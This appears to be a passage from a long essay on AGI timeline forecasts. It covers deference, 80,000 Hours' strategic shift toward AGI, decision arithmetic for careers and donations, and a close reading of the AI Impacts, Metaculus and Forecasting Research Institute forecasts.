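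Garfinkel does this with Yudkowsky. He is mainly concerned with Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI, but one of his examples is a timeline. In 2001, Yudkowsky predicted that his small team would probably build an AI beyond human level around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller survey would give a more positive impression. The examples are therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident at times, but not good evidence of how often he has been wrong.

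Critics of the post replied that forecasters with no embarrassing predictions have often made no bold ones, and that anyone who works on a new subject early can be expected to have a mixed record. They have a point, though someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be a poor judge of how near it is. Critics also objected that some people publish their independent impressions, while others publish beliefs they have adjusted toward everyone else's. The second group will tend to look more moderate and better calibrated, even if they have contributed no evidence of their own. Readers who defer to them because of their records will be relying on views that were partly copied from others.

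### Reporting an impression and its sources separately

Clarke proposed that people who rely on others for their timelines should say whom they rely on and how. A person might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but has not checked the model's assumptions. Someone else might say that he defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about timelines most, or that he has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. Clarke also suggested that anyone who asks for a timeline should ask how the other person arrived at it.

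A fuller answer would state the two kinds of belief separately. The researcher whose own impression was 2045, but who planned around 2036, could give both dates and add that the specialists who say 2032 all rely on the same model of computing power. Listeners could then avoid counting each specialist as an independent source. If someone later found an error in the model, she and her listeners would know which part of her estimate to revisit.

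Saying whom you rely on for a timeline takes longer than giving a year, and people may be embarrassed to admit how little of their view is their own. If a community respects only people with independent views, its members will be tempted to claim they have them, as some of Clarke's respondents may have done. People are therefore more likely to say whom they rely on if experienced researchers openly do the same.

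Separate reporting would also have stopped the cascade about 2040. The third speaker could have said, "My own hunch is 'after', but I'm going with 'before' because of the first two." She would still have acted on the best evidence she had, and the fourth speaker would have had three hunches to work with instead of two.

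## How 80,000 Hours turned timelines into career advice

80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in an average working life, is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Many of its readers have no AI timeline of their own, so the organisation's view can affect what they study and which jobs they apply for.

### The decision to concentrate on AGI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It made the change mainly because it believed that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030 (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). In the full announcement, 80,000 Hours said this was "far from guaranteed" but much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that the risks were serious, that few people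 were working on them, and that there was still time to influence AGI before governments settled the laws.

The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the forecast determined how much of everything else to give up, not which problem came first. The forecast is also a weak claim, since "plausible" has no number attached and could mean a 10% chance. It would still hold if a check moved the median date from 2031 to 2036. That protects the decision against an error in any one forecast, but it also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the claim.

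80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it expected those areas to become more neglected. Existing articles would stay online, and the job board would still list jobs outside AI but set a higher bar for them. One reader replied that no newer group could quickly replace a general adviser that had built trust over thirteen years. She would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI. She also argued that if transformative AI were five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics would need to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the timeline. A staff member answered that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the existing site did not convey how urgent its staff thought the problem was.

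80,000 Hours said in its announcement that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it did not list any. A forum user, untanglerfish, proposed that it commit in writing to returning to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models had not passed a stated test by 2030. This commitment would have given the word "plausible" a meaning that others could check.

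### The forecasts behind the decision

A day after the announcement, the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd published a review of expert opinion. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, compared five groups, and the current version is 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The year by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance varies widely:

- leaders of AI companies: 2026
- Metaculus forecasters: 2027
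- the Samotsvety team, who follow AI closely: about 2029
- researchers who had published on AI, surveyed in 2023: about 2032
- superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, surveyed in 2022: 2047

The groups were not all forecasting the same event. Todd notes that the company leaders gave no clear definition, that the researchers forecast when machines would be better than people at every task, and that the other three groups used a definition that includes robotics. He also finds a weakness in every group. The superforecasters, for instance, answered before ChatGPT was released and have already been wrong about the growth of computing power. Todd concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable, and that together they neither rule in nor rule out AGI before 2030.

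This is enough to support "plausible", though the five groups provide less evidence than five independent ones would. Todd says Metaculus users and Samotsvety's members are probably unusually interested in AI, and the company leaders obviously are. He prefers to estimate the date himself from trends in computing power and algorithms, and uses the expert forecasts to check whether his answer is reasonable.

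Todd defends acting on divided expert opinion with an analogy. If 30% of experts said an aeroplane would explode, nobody should board it just because the other 70% disagreed. He is right that a danger can justify action when its probability is well under 50%. But a passenger who refuses to board loses only a flight, whereas 80,000 Hours gave up most of its new work on other problems. The probability needed to justify that depends on how valuable the other work was, which the review does not estimate.

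According to Wiblin (2026), who hosts the organisation's podcast, early dates became popular in the AI world at the beginning of 2025, but by the end of the year people's forecasts were later than before the excitement began. The announcement came near the height of that excitement. Metaculus forecasters moved their median later by two years, to 2033, but 80,000 Hours kept its strategy, as one would expect if it was relying on early dates being plausible and not on a particular median.

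Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the mood then reversed again. In January he had said that fully automated AI research would shock him in 2027, was imaginable in 2028, and began to seem plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved each of these a year earlier. He also partly withdrew his argument that much of the progress in 2025 came from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would soon make them too expensive to use. Redwood Research had since estimated that successful AI work cost around 3% as much as hiring a person for the same task, and that this figure was not rising. Wiblin could tell which part of his January view to change because he had said what it depended on.

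### Three scenarios in the 2026 advice

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, as they predict, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages and delays push automated research into the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress may level off for several decades.

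The advice for each differs because people with more time gain more from building skills and trying out options. Todd argued for acting as if the earliest scenario were true because the world would be least prepared, so each person's work would matter most. But he also argued that if AGI arrives in 2029, a student who has just started college might not graduate in time, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. As a compromise, he suggests aiming at a date somewhat later than the earliest scenario. He advises students to lean towards the middle scenario, and established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, to concentrate on the early one.

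The best year to aim for is the one that maximizes the product of the probability of arrival then, the value of each piece of work, and the person's ability to do it. Todd says it is where the person's rising ability crosses the falling value of early work. That is a useful picture but not quite correct, because the crossing point depends on the units used for the two curves.

The source of a forecast can get lost when someone passes it on. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, wrote in her summary that some leading AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI starting to automate AI research this year, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. A reader of the summary alone would think that one group of researchers had made both forecasts. In the interview, Todd attributed the 10% to unnamed people whose forecasting records he thought were among the best, and the 60% to Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose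 figure he said probably reflected the views of many people inside the AI companies. When asked whether he himself expected automation soon, Todd began his answer with "I don't know".

Todd also remarked that extending the growth of AI companies' revenue for three years seems to imply AGI in three or four years. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the output of the entire world economy in early 2028. The growth is real, but it clearly has to slow, so extending it is not a reliable way to predict when AGI will arrive. That depends on when the growth slows and what AI can do by then.

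### A choice between training and work

Suppose a graduate has to choose between training for five years and starting work on AI safety now. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from 80,000 Hours. She thinks there is a 55% chance that AGI will arrive in 3 years, a 25% chance that it will arrive in 15 and a 20% chance that it will arrive in 40. She counts a year of untrained work as one unit and a year of trained work as two. She assumes she produces nothing while training and her work stops mattering once AGI arrives.

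| AGI arrives in | Probability | Train first | Work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 55% | 0 | 3 |
| 15 years | 25% | 10 × 2 = 20 | 15 |
| 40 years | 20% | 35 × 2 = 70 | 40 |
| Weighted average | | 19.0 | 13.4 |

Training is clearly the better choice on average, because she loses 3 units if AGI comes early but gains 5 or 30 if it comes later. If she planned only for her median date, which is three years away, she would start work at once instead.

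She might now wonder whether to check the forecast behind her 55%. Let p be the probability of the three-year case, and keep the other two cases in the same proportion to each other. If AGI does not arrive in three years, training gains her an average of 16.1 units. It is therefore the better choice as long as

16.1 × (1 − p) > 3 × p,

which holds until p reaches about 84%. If she spent a month examining a timeline model and moved from 55% to 70%, she would be better informed and would still choose to train.

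### What a check is worth

A check has value for a decision only if some possible result would change it. Its value is the average outcome when she chooses after seeing the result, minus the outcome of the choice she would make anyway. Even a perfect forecast would be worth 1.65 units to her, or about 20 months of untrained work, because it would save her three units in the 55% of cases where AGI comes early and change nothing in the rest. Suppose a realistic check would leave her estimate of the chance of early AGI at either 90% or 20%, with equal probability. It would be worth about half a unit, or six months of work, so spending a month on it would be reasonable. A check that could only move her estimate to 40% or 70% would be worth nothing for this decision, because she would make the same choice either way.

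Other assumptions deserve more of her attention, such as how much more valuable training would make her work. If trained work were worth less than about 1.4 times as much as untrained work, she should start working now. She could learn more about this from a few people who had finished the same training than from any timeline model.

Her decision also depends heavily on the 40-year case, which supplies 14 of training's 19 units. If she ruled it out and gave its 20% to the 15-year case, training would win by only 9 units to 8.4, and she should switch to direct work once p passed 62.5%. The move from 55% to 70% would then change her decision. She should therefore first ask whether AGI could take decades, and then whether it could come in three years.

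Wiblin gives four reasons not to rule out later dates. Nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. Current models may lack something essential, such as original insight or the ability to learn from few examples. Training on tasks that a computer can grade, such as coding, may not carry over to messier work. And even fully automated research might speed up only slightly if companies lack the computing power to run more experiments. These reasons make it hard to justify a near-zero probability that AGI will take 40 years, though they do not show that the probability is 20%.

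### Planning over a broad range

Toby Ord defends this way of planning in his essay for Forethought. He thinks each person should spread probability widely instead of choosing a side, because informed people have disagreed about timelines for years. His own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is convenient, and compares people who do this to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

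The graduate's choice supports him, because planning for the median gave her the wrong answer. Her case also shows the weakness of other rules based on a single date. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people should perhaps plan for the date by which they think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving, as a compromise between the likely dates and the more urgent ones. For the graduate, this date is also three years away, so she would go straight to work under this rule. Delaney acknowledges that the rule is very simple and that in theory people should weigh all the possible dates.

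Ord thinks that governments and universities do too little to prepare for early AGI. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be betting too heavily on an early date, though he isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of their work. His essay could therefore reasonably lead a civil servant to hurry and an AI safety researcher to start a slower project.

### Whether early work has more leverage

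Some AI safety researchers accept Ord's broad range but still think most people should focus on early dates. They argue that work has more effect if AGI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. They also expect work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AGI comes late.

In the graduate's case, a year of work before an early AGI would have to count about 4.4 times as much as a year before a later one to change her choice. This is demanding but not absurd. If a check raised her probability of an early AGI from 55% to 70%, the figure would fall to about 2.3. A check that wouldn't change her choice by itself could therefore change it if she already believed that early work counts, say, three times as much.

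Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tests the claim for automated AI research arriving in 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of preventing AI from taking over has two factors:

value = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover.

People who favour early dates usually discuss only the first factor. Two researchers estimated the second by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later mistakes in acting on those values. One estimated that the future would be worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and the other estimated 54%. Someone would therefore need to reduce the risk by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the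 2035 case.

These are rough guesses, and the researchers say they could easily have ranked the early date highest on a different day. The note also seems to contain a small arithmetic error. One researcher's four printed probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given, and correcting this would cut the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. The comparison between 2027 and 2035 would not change.

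Forethought gives different advice to different groups. It thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today may well achieve enough extra risk reduction to justify concentrating on early dates. It says funders should aim nearer to 2035, and people trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively aim for around 2045. Todd likewise distinguishes between students and established people. An established researcher can use whatever leverage the next three years offer and would gain little from more training. The graduate would spend part of those years learning the job, so her early work may be worth less than one unit a year.

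### Acting on what is already known

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend far too much time on timelines. They say the danger has for years been close enough to act on, and that a good plan should not depend on each new forecast. They have seen people abandon a project that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster and often worse. A project also does some good before it peaks, so it is a mistake to count it as worthless if it isn't finished by the median date.

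They are largely right about the graduate, since she would make the same choice at any probability of early arrival from zero to 84%. But she knows this only because she wrote down the alternatives and looked for the probability at which her choice would change. Other people may be much closer to their own threshold. Forecasts can also help persuade officials who do not yet believe that advanced AI could come soon, though campaigners worry that these officials will argue about when it will arrive instead of how dangerous it is.

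A related argument is that the decision to do a PhD depends little on timelines. How well a person suits a particular project and supervisor can easily change the PhD's value by more than any plausible change in timelines. Some careers require the degree, so skipping it leads to a different career rather than an earlier start in the same one. Doctoral students also do research, so a PhD is not simply a delay. If the graduate produced half a unit a year during her five years of training, her average would rise to about 21, and she should train unless the chance of early arrival exceeded about 93%.

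The objection is that a timeline can matter for a community even when it doesn't for most of its members. At 55%, training is worthwhile for anyone whose trained work would be worth at least 1.41 times their untrained work. At 70%, the threshold rises to 1.57. The graduate, whose work would be worth twice as much after training, should still train, but someone whose work would be worth 1.5 times as much should now start work instead. If thousands of people are deciding, an earlier timeline should mean somewhat fewer doctorates, though most people who were well suited to one should still do it.

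### Quick projects and slow foundations

Researchers face a similar choice between projects that produce results within a year or two and foundations that take much longer, such as a new field or a new theory. If a slow project produces nothing until it is finished, its expected value falls in proportion to the chance that AGI comes first. At Ord's one-in-five chance for a five-year project, the finished project would have to be worth 1.25 times as much as everything else the researcher could finish in those five years. If the chance were 55%, it would have to be worth about 2.2 times as much. If early work has extra leverage, the slow project would have to be worth even more.

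Ord thinks that many slow projects would pass, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He guesses that an option with a payoff 5 to 10 years away would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give more to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Another is the field of AI governance, which hardly existed ten years ago. These examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but the average new organisation or field achieves far less, so a researcher should consider failures as well as successes when she estimates the value of her own project.

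When AGI arrives also affects what kind of work is worth doing. Forethought expects that detailed plans using existing safety techniques will be most valuable if AGI comes soon, and that an AI safety community in China will be more valuable if it comes later, partly because building one takes years. Ord adds that by 2035 the leading companies, the technology and the public mood could all be different. So a researcher who chooses a slow project because AGI may be far off should avoid tying it to the design of today's models or to the people now in charge.

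### How fast to give

Donors have to decide how much to spend now and how much to invest for later. Investing first leaves a donor with more to give if AGI comes late, but if it comes soon, the money still invested will have done nothing to make it safer. Ignoring investment returns, a fund that spends 3% of its capital a year will have used less than 9% of it after three years. A fund that spends 35% a year will have used over 70% by then, and almost all of it after 15 years.

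Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool to calculate the best rate of spending. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35%, depending on timelines and other assumptions. They estimated that the actual rate at the time was at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5% to 15% more good than spending only the interest. Cook and Corlouer say that several researchers had previously recommended investing now to give more later.

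An older model gives lower spending rates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends spending nothing while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, and about 3% a year once the median date is a few decades away or less. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses the same model and finds that the best rate stays at or below 5% even on an aggressive timeline. The older model's maximum of 5% is therefore the minimum in the other model. A donor who checked her timeline but not the model could miss the assumption that matters most.

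*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* finds that spending should be highest after the most likely year of AGI's arrival. One reader found this strange and wondered whether it counted against the whole model. It doesn't necessarily, because AGI can be more likely to arrive after that year than by it. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, leaves a 73% chance that AGI arrives after its most likely year. If it did, donors who had spent everything by then would have nothing left.

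The 3% figure for actual spending is now four years old, and the amount of money has changed since then. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AGI comes soon, because many of its members and donors have investments in AI companies. But these investments would grow fastest when there was least time to spend the money. Forethought doubts that anyone could spend tens of billions of dollars usefully within a couple of years, because new organisations have to hire and train people before they can do much. A donor who wants to be ready for early AGI may therefore have to start building those organisations well before she is confident of the date.

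## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms asked

Many of the dates that people repeat as what "experts expect" come from AI researchers and Metaculus forecasters, two of the five groups that Benjamin Todd compared for 80,000 Hours. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast well, has supplied another since 2025 through its own panel of experts. The latest median dates are 2042 for the AI researchers, 2032 for Metaculus and 2050 for the institute's panel. Each group was forecasting a different event, so the gaps between these dates don't show how far the groups disagree.

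### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Katja Grace leads the surveys. She and her colleagues write to every recent author they can reach from a list of leading AI conferences and journals. The list covered two conferences for the first two surveys and six venues for the last two. The table gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reaches 50%.

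| Survey | Respondents | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts first reported the 2060 date as 2059 and then corrected its code, so people cite both years. The organisation published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after it collected the answers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

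*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) records a response rate of 21% in 2016. The rate fell to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This matters if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace explains that her team pays respondents, sends many reminders and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid especially attracting people with strong views on AI's dangers. The team also looked up many of the people who had not replied in 2023. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

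Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues on the list. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### From individual answers to one date

The 2047 date was not the most common answer, or the answer of a typical respondent. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, which gave a smooth curve F(t) for the chance of arrival by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

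F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks.

Very different sets of opinions can average to 50%. Suppose five researchers put the chance that the machines will arrive by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 60%, 3% and 2%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, even though three of the five think the machines will probably arrive by then and the other two think it very unlikely. Similarly, the 2023 survey's combined 10% chance by 2027 could mean that every respondent gave 10%, or that a tenth of them were certain and the rest gave zero. The actual answers fell between these extremes and varied widely.

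The date also depends on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The other half were asked for the probability at three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. In 2023 the combined median was 17 years away (about 2040) for the first half and 34 years away (about 2057) for the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 17-year gap between the halves is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the wording does not explain that change, because both surveys used both versions, and even the later of the two 2023 medians was earlier than the combined 2022 median.

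Fitting a curve can also produce dates well beyond anything in the questions. Suppose a researcher gives an AI milestone a 7% chance of arriving within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50. A gamma curve through these points reaches 50% after about 97 years. She has said only that arrival within 50 years is unlikely, and the 97-year figure comes from the shape of the curve. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never arrive. Both problems matter most for distant dates such as 2116.

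### Why tasks and occupations came out 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues used two descriptions of machines that outperform people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, they asked respondents to ignore work in which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to forecast when automation would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it.

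Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the 2023 respondents put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues chose at random who received which questions, and only 774 people answered the one about occupations. Two random samples of the same profession thus gave very different answers to nearly the same question, but this doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves.

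Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible causes:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before they forecast the automation of all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made the whole goal seem further away.
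- The word "occupation" may have reminded people of physical work, which "task" did not.
- Some people may have forecast when employers would replace their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last give little support to the third explanation. Respondents most often chose work in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Apart from surgery and some other medical work, few of these jobs depend on manual skill. The fourth explanation is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the respondents read the opposite.

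The gap between the two dates has lasted through all four surveys and was still 56 years in the latest one, which gave 2042 and 2098. Quoting only 2042 means choosing one of two answers, and nothing in the wording or the data shows which is closer to what AI researchers believe. The change over time is better evidence than either date, since the questions have stayed almost the same. But Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, while the two general dates moved by 13 and 48 years. Researchers seem much less committed to their long-range dates than to their expectations for particular tasks.

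### "Human-level intelligence by 2047"

When a journal published the 2023 survey two years later, the payments news site PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The survey question described machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is far beyond human level. "Could" is also wrong for a date with a 50% chance, because the same respondents gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027. It would have been accurate to write that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at everything by 2047, or by 2116 when the question was about jobs.

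Other surveys have used similar names for easier goals. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues used the same abbreviation as Grace, HLMI, for "human-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. If a chart put their date on the same line as Grace's, part of the apparent change in opinion would come from the difference in definitions.

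In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, loosely defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought such a system existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The poll was small, and AI had advanced for nearly two years since the last AI Impacts survey, so the looser definition may not explain the whole difference between the two surveys' results.

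### What Metaculus forecasters are predicting

People who quote a Metaculus date for AGI may mean either of two questions. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is about a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize for chatbots
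- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that test common sense by making the reader work out what a pronoun refers to
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

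The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Copies of its criteria on Longterm Wiki and in Mantic's *When will the first general AI system be devised* also contain four tests:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to unmask the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions and with suitable robotic hardware
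- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question set by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with its first answer

These criteria are much more specific than the European Commission's "approach human reasoning", and forecasters can argue about them productively. But they can differ from what most people mean by AGI. An AI system could do nearly all office work superbly, yet the harder question would remain unresolved if no robot had built the car. Another system could pass all four tests and still be unable to keep a small company's accounts.

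Passing some of the tests also depends on more than ability. Developers train current models on vast amounts of text from the web, which very probably includes more than ten SAT papers, and that would disqualify a model even if it got every SAT question right. Someone also has to run the Turing tests, and Metaculus staff have to accept that they were well designed. A forecaster who gives 2028 for the easier question might therefore believe that the abilities will exist earlier or already exist.

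### How the Metaculus dates have moved

Sarma and colleagues report that, over about five years, the Metaculus medians fell from roughly 50 years away to about five. They have since moved later. In December 2024, the median for weakly general AI was October 2026, and in February 2025, the median for the first general system was April 2030. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed medians of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system.

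This looks as though forecasters have become more sceptical, but the opposite is probably true. As with Kokotajlo's forecast, the passing of time alone would have moved the median later:

1. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters put a 25% chance on weakly general AI by September 2025, 50% by October 2026 and 75% by May 2029.
2. If the probability is spread evenly between these dates, about 45% of it had passed by late July 2026 without the question resolving.
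3. The new median is the date that covers half of the remaining 55%, which is early 2029.

The actual median was August 2028, around half a year earlier than that. For the first general system, the same method gives late 2033, a year later than the actual median. Both results are approximate because the quartiles show only part of each curve. Still, they suggest that AI progress had exceeded Metaculus forecasters' expectations, even though the forecast dates had moved later.

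Anyone can register with Metaculus and predict, and about 1,900 people have forecast on the harder question. Some of them are experts, but Metaculus did not select them for knowledge of AI, so "Experts expect AGI in 2032" would also misdescribe the forecasters.

### The condition on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute selects the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). They include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and the panel also has a separate group of superforecasters. For the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the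 equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute then asked its panel about the date of AGI in two steps, as described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then forecast the year, assuming that this would happen. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

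The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Putting it back gives

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, so a reader who reports that they "expect AGI in 2050" is presenting a probability below 50% as a prediction. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, halfway between the published figures for 2050 and 2065, so the median without the condition is about 2057. This is only an estimate, because the institute published the median answer to each question separately, and the product of those medians may not equal the median of the experts' individual products.

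The same adjustment turns the 25% chance by 2039 into 20%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance for the century, with a conditional median of 2047. That matches the year in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the two groups forecast different events under different conditions, so the match does not confirm either date.

The institute's wording varies. A footnote to the same article describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile and omits the limit on cost. Anyone who copied the footnote's definition would attach the 2050 date to a different event.

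### When a share of votes became a probability

A subtle change in wording can alter what a number means, as an earlier LEAP result shows. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prizewinning novels and compress years of research into days. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events, as a reader pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

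Suppose every expert is sure that progress will not be rapid but expects 23% of colleagues to say that it was. The average answer is then 23%, although every expert thinks rapid progress has almost no chance. The institute later corrected its wording. Its AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answer is still a forecast of the panel's opinion, and panelists could be slow to agree that a system qualifies.

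### The three sources side by side

| Source | What has to happen | Who forecast it, and when | Condition | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | None stated | 2098 |
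| Metaculus, weakly general | One system passes four tests of conversation, common sense, mathematics and game playing | About 1,800 users of the site, July 2026 | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general | One system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | About 1,900 users of the site, July 2026 | None | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that an affordable system outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | Selected experts, April and May 2026 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 (about 2057 without the condition) |

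Some decisions are the same whichever source is used. The graduate who would train first unless the chance of AGI within three years exceeded 84% would still train first under every row of this table, because even the Metaculus median for weakly general AI is two years away and leaves substantial probability for later dates.

The difference between these forecasts matters more to a funder considering a ten-year project that would finish in 2036 and be worthless if AGI arrived first. The chance of that is below 20% on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures but above 50% on the harder Metaculus question, so the project would have to be far more valuable to justify the wait under the Metaculus forecast.

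The funder can choose between these figures by asking which event would make the project worthless. If the project retrains office workers for other office jobs, a cheap system that outperforms professionals in all of those jobs would do that, but a robot that can build a model Ferrari would not. She should therefore start from the panel's forecast, even if she thinks Metaculus users are better forecasters, because they were predicting an event that matters less to her.

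## Forecasts whose dates have passed

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the forecasts of AGI whose dates have passed were wrong. The forecasts that have come true were about other things, such as exam scores. Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts, but readers still have to judge how relevant these failures and successes are to forecasts of AGI today.

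### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 dated predictions of when AI would match human abilities. These came from 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had found in literature from 1950 onwards. Armstrong turned each dated prediction into a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the date with a 50% probability if there was one. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He also had to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a deadline or a range starting when the prediction was made.

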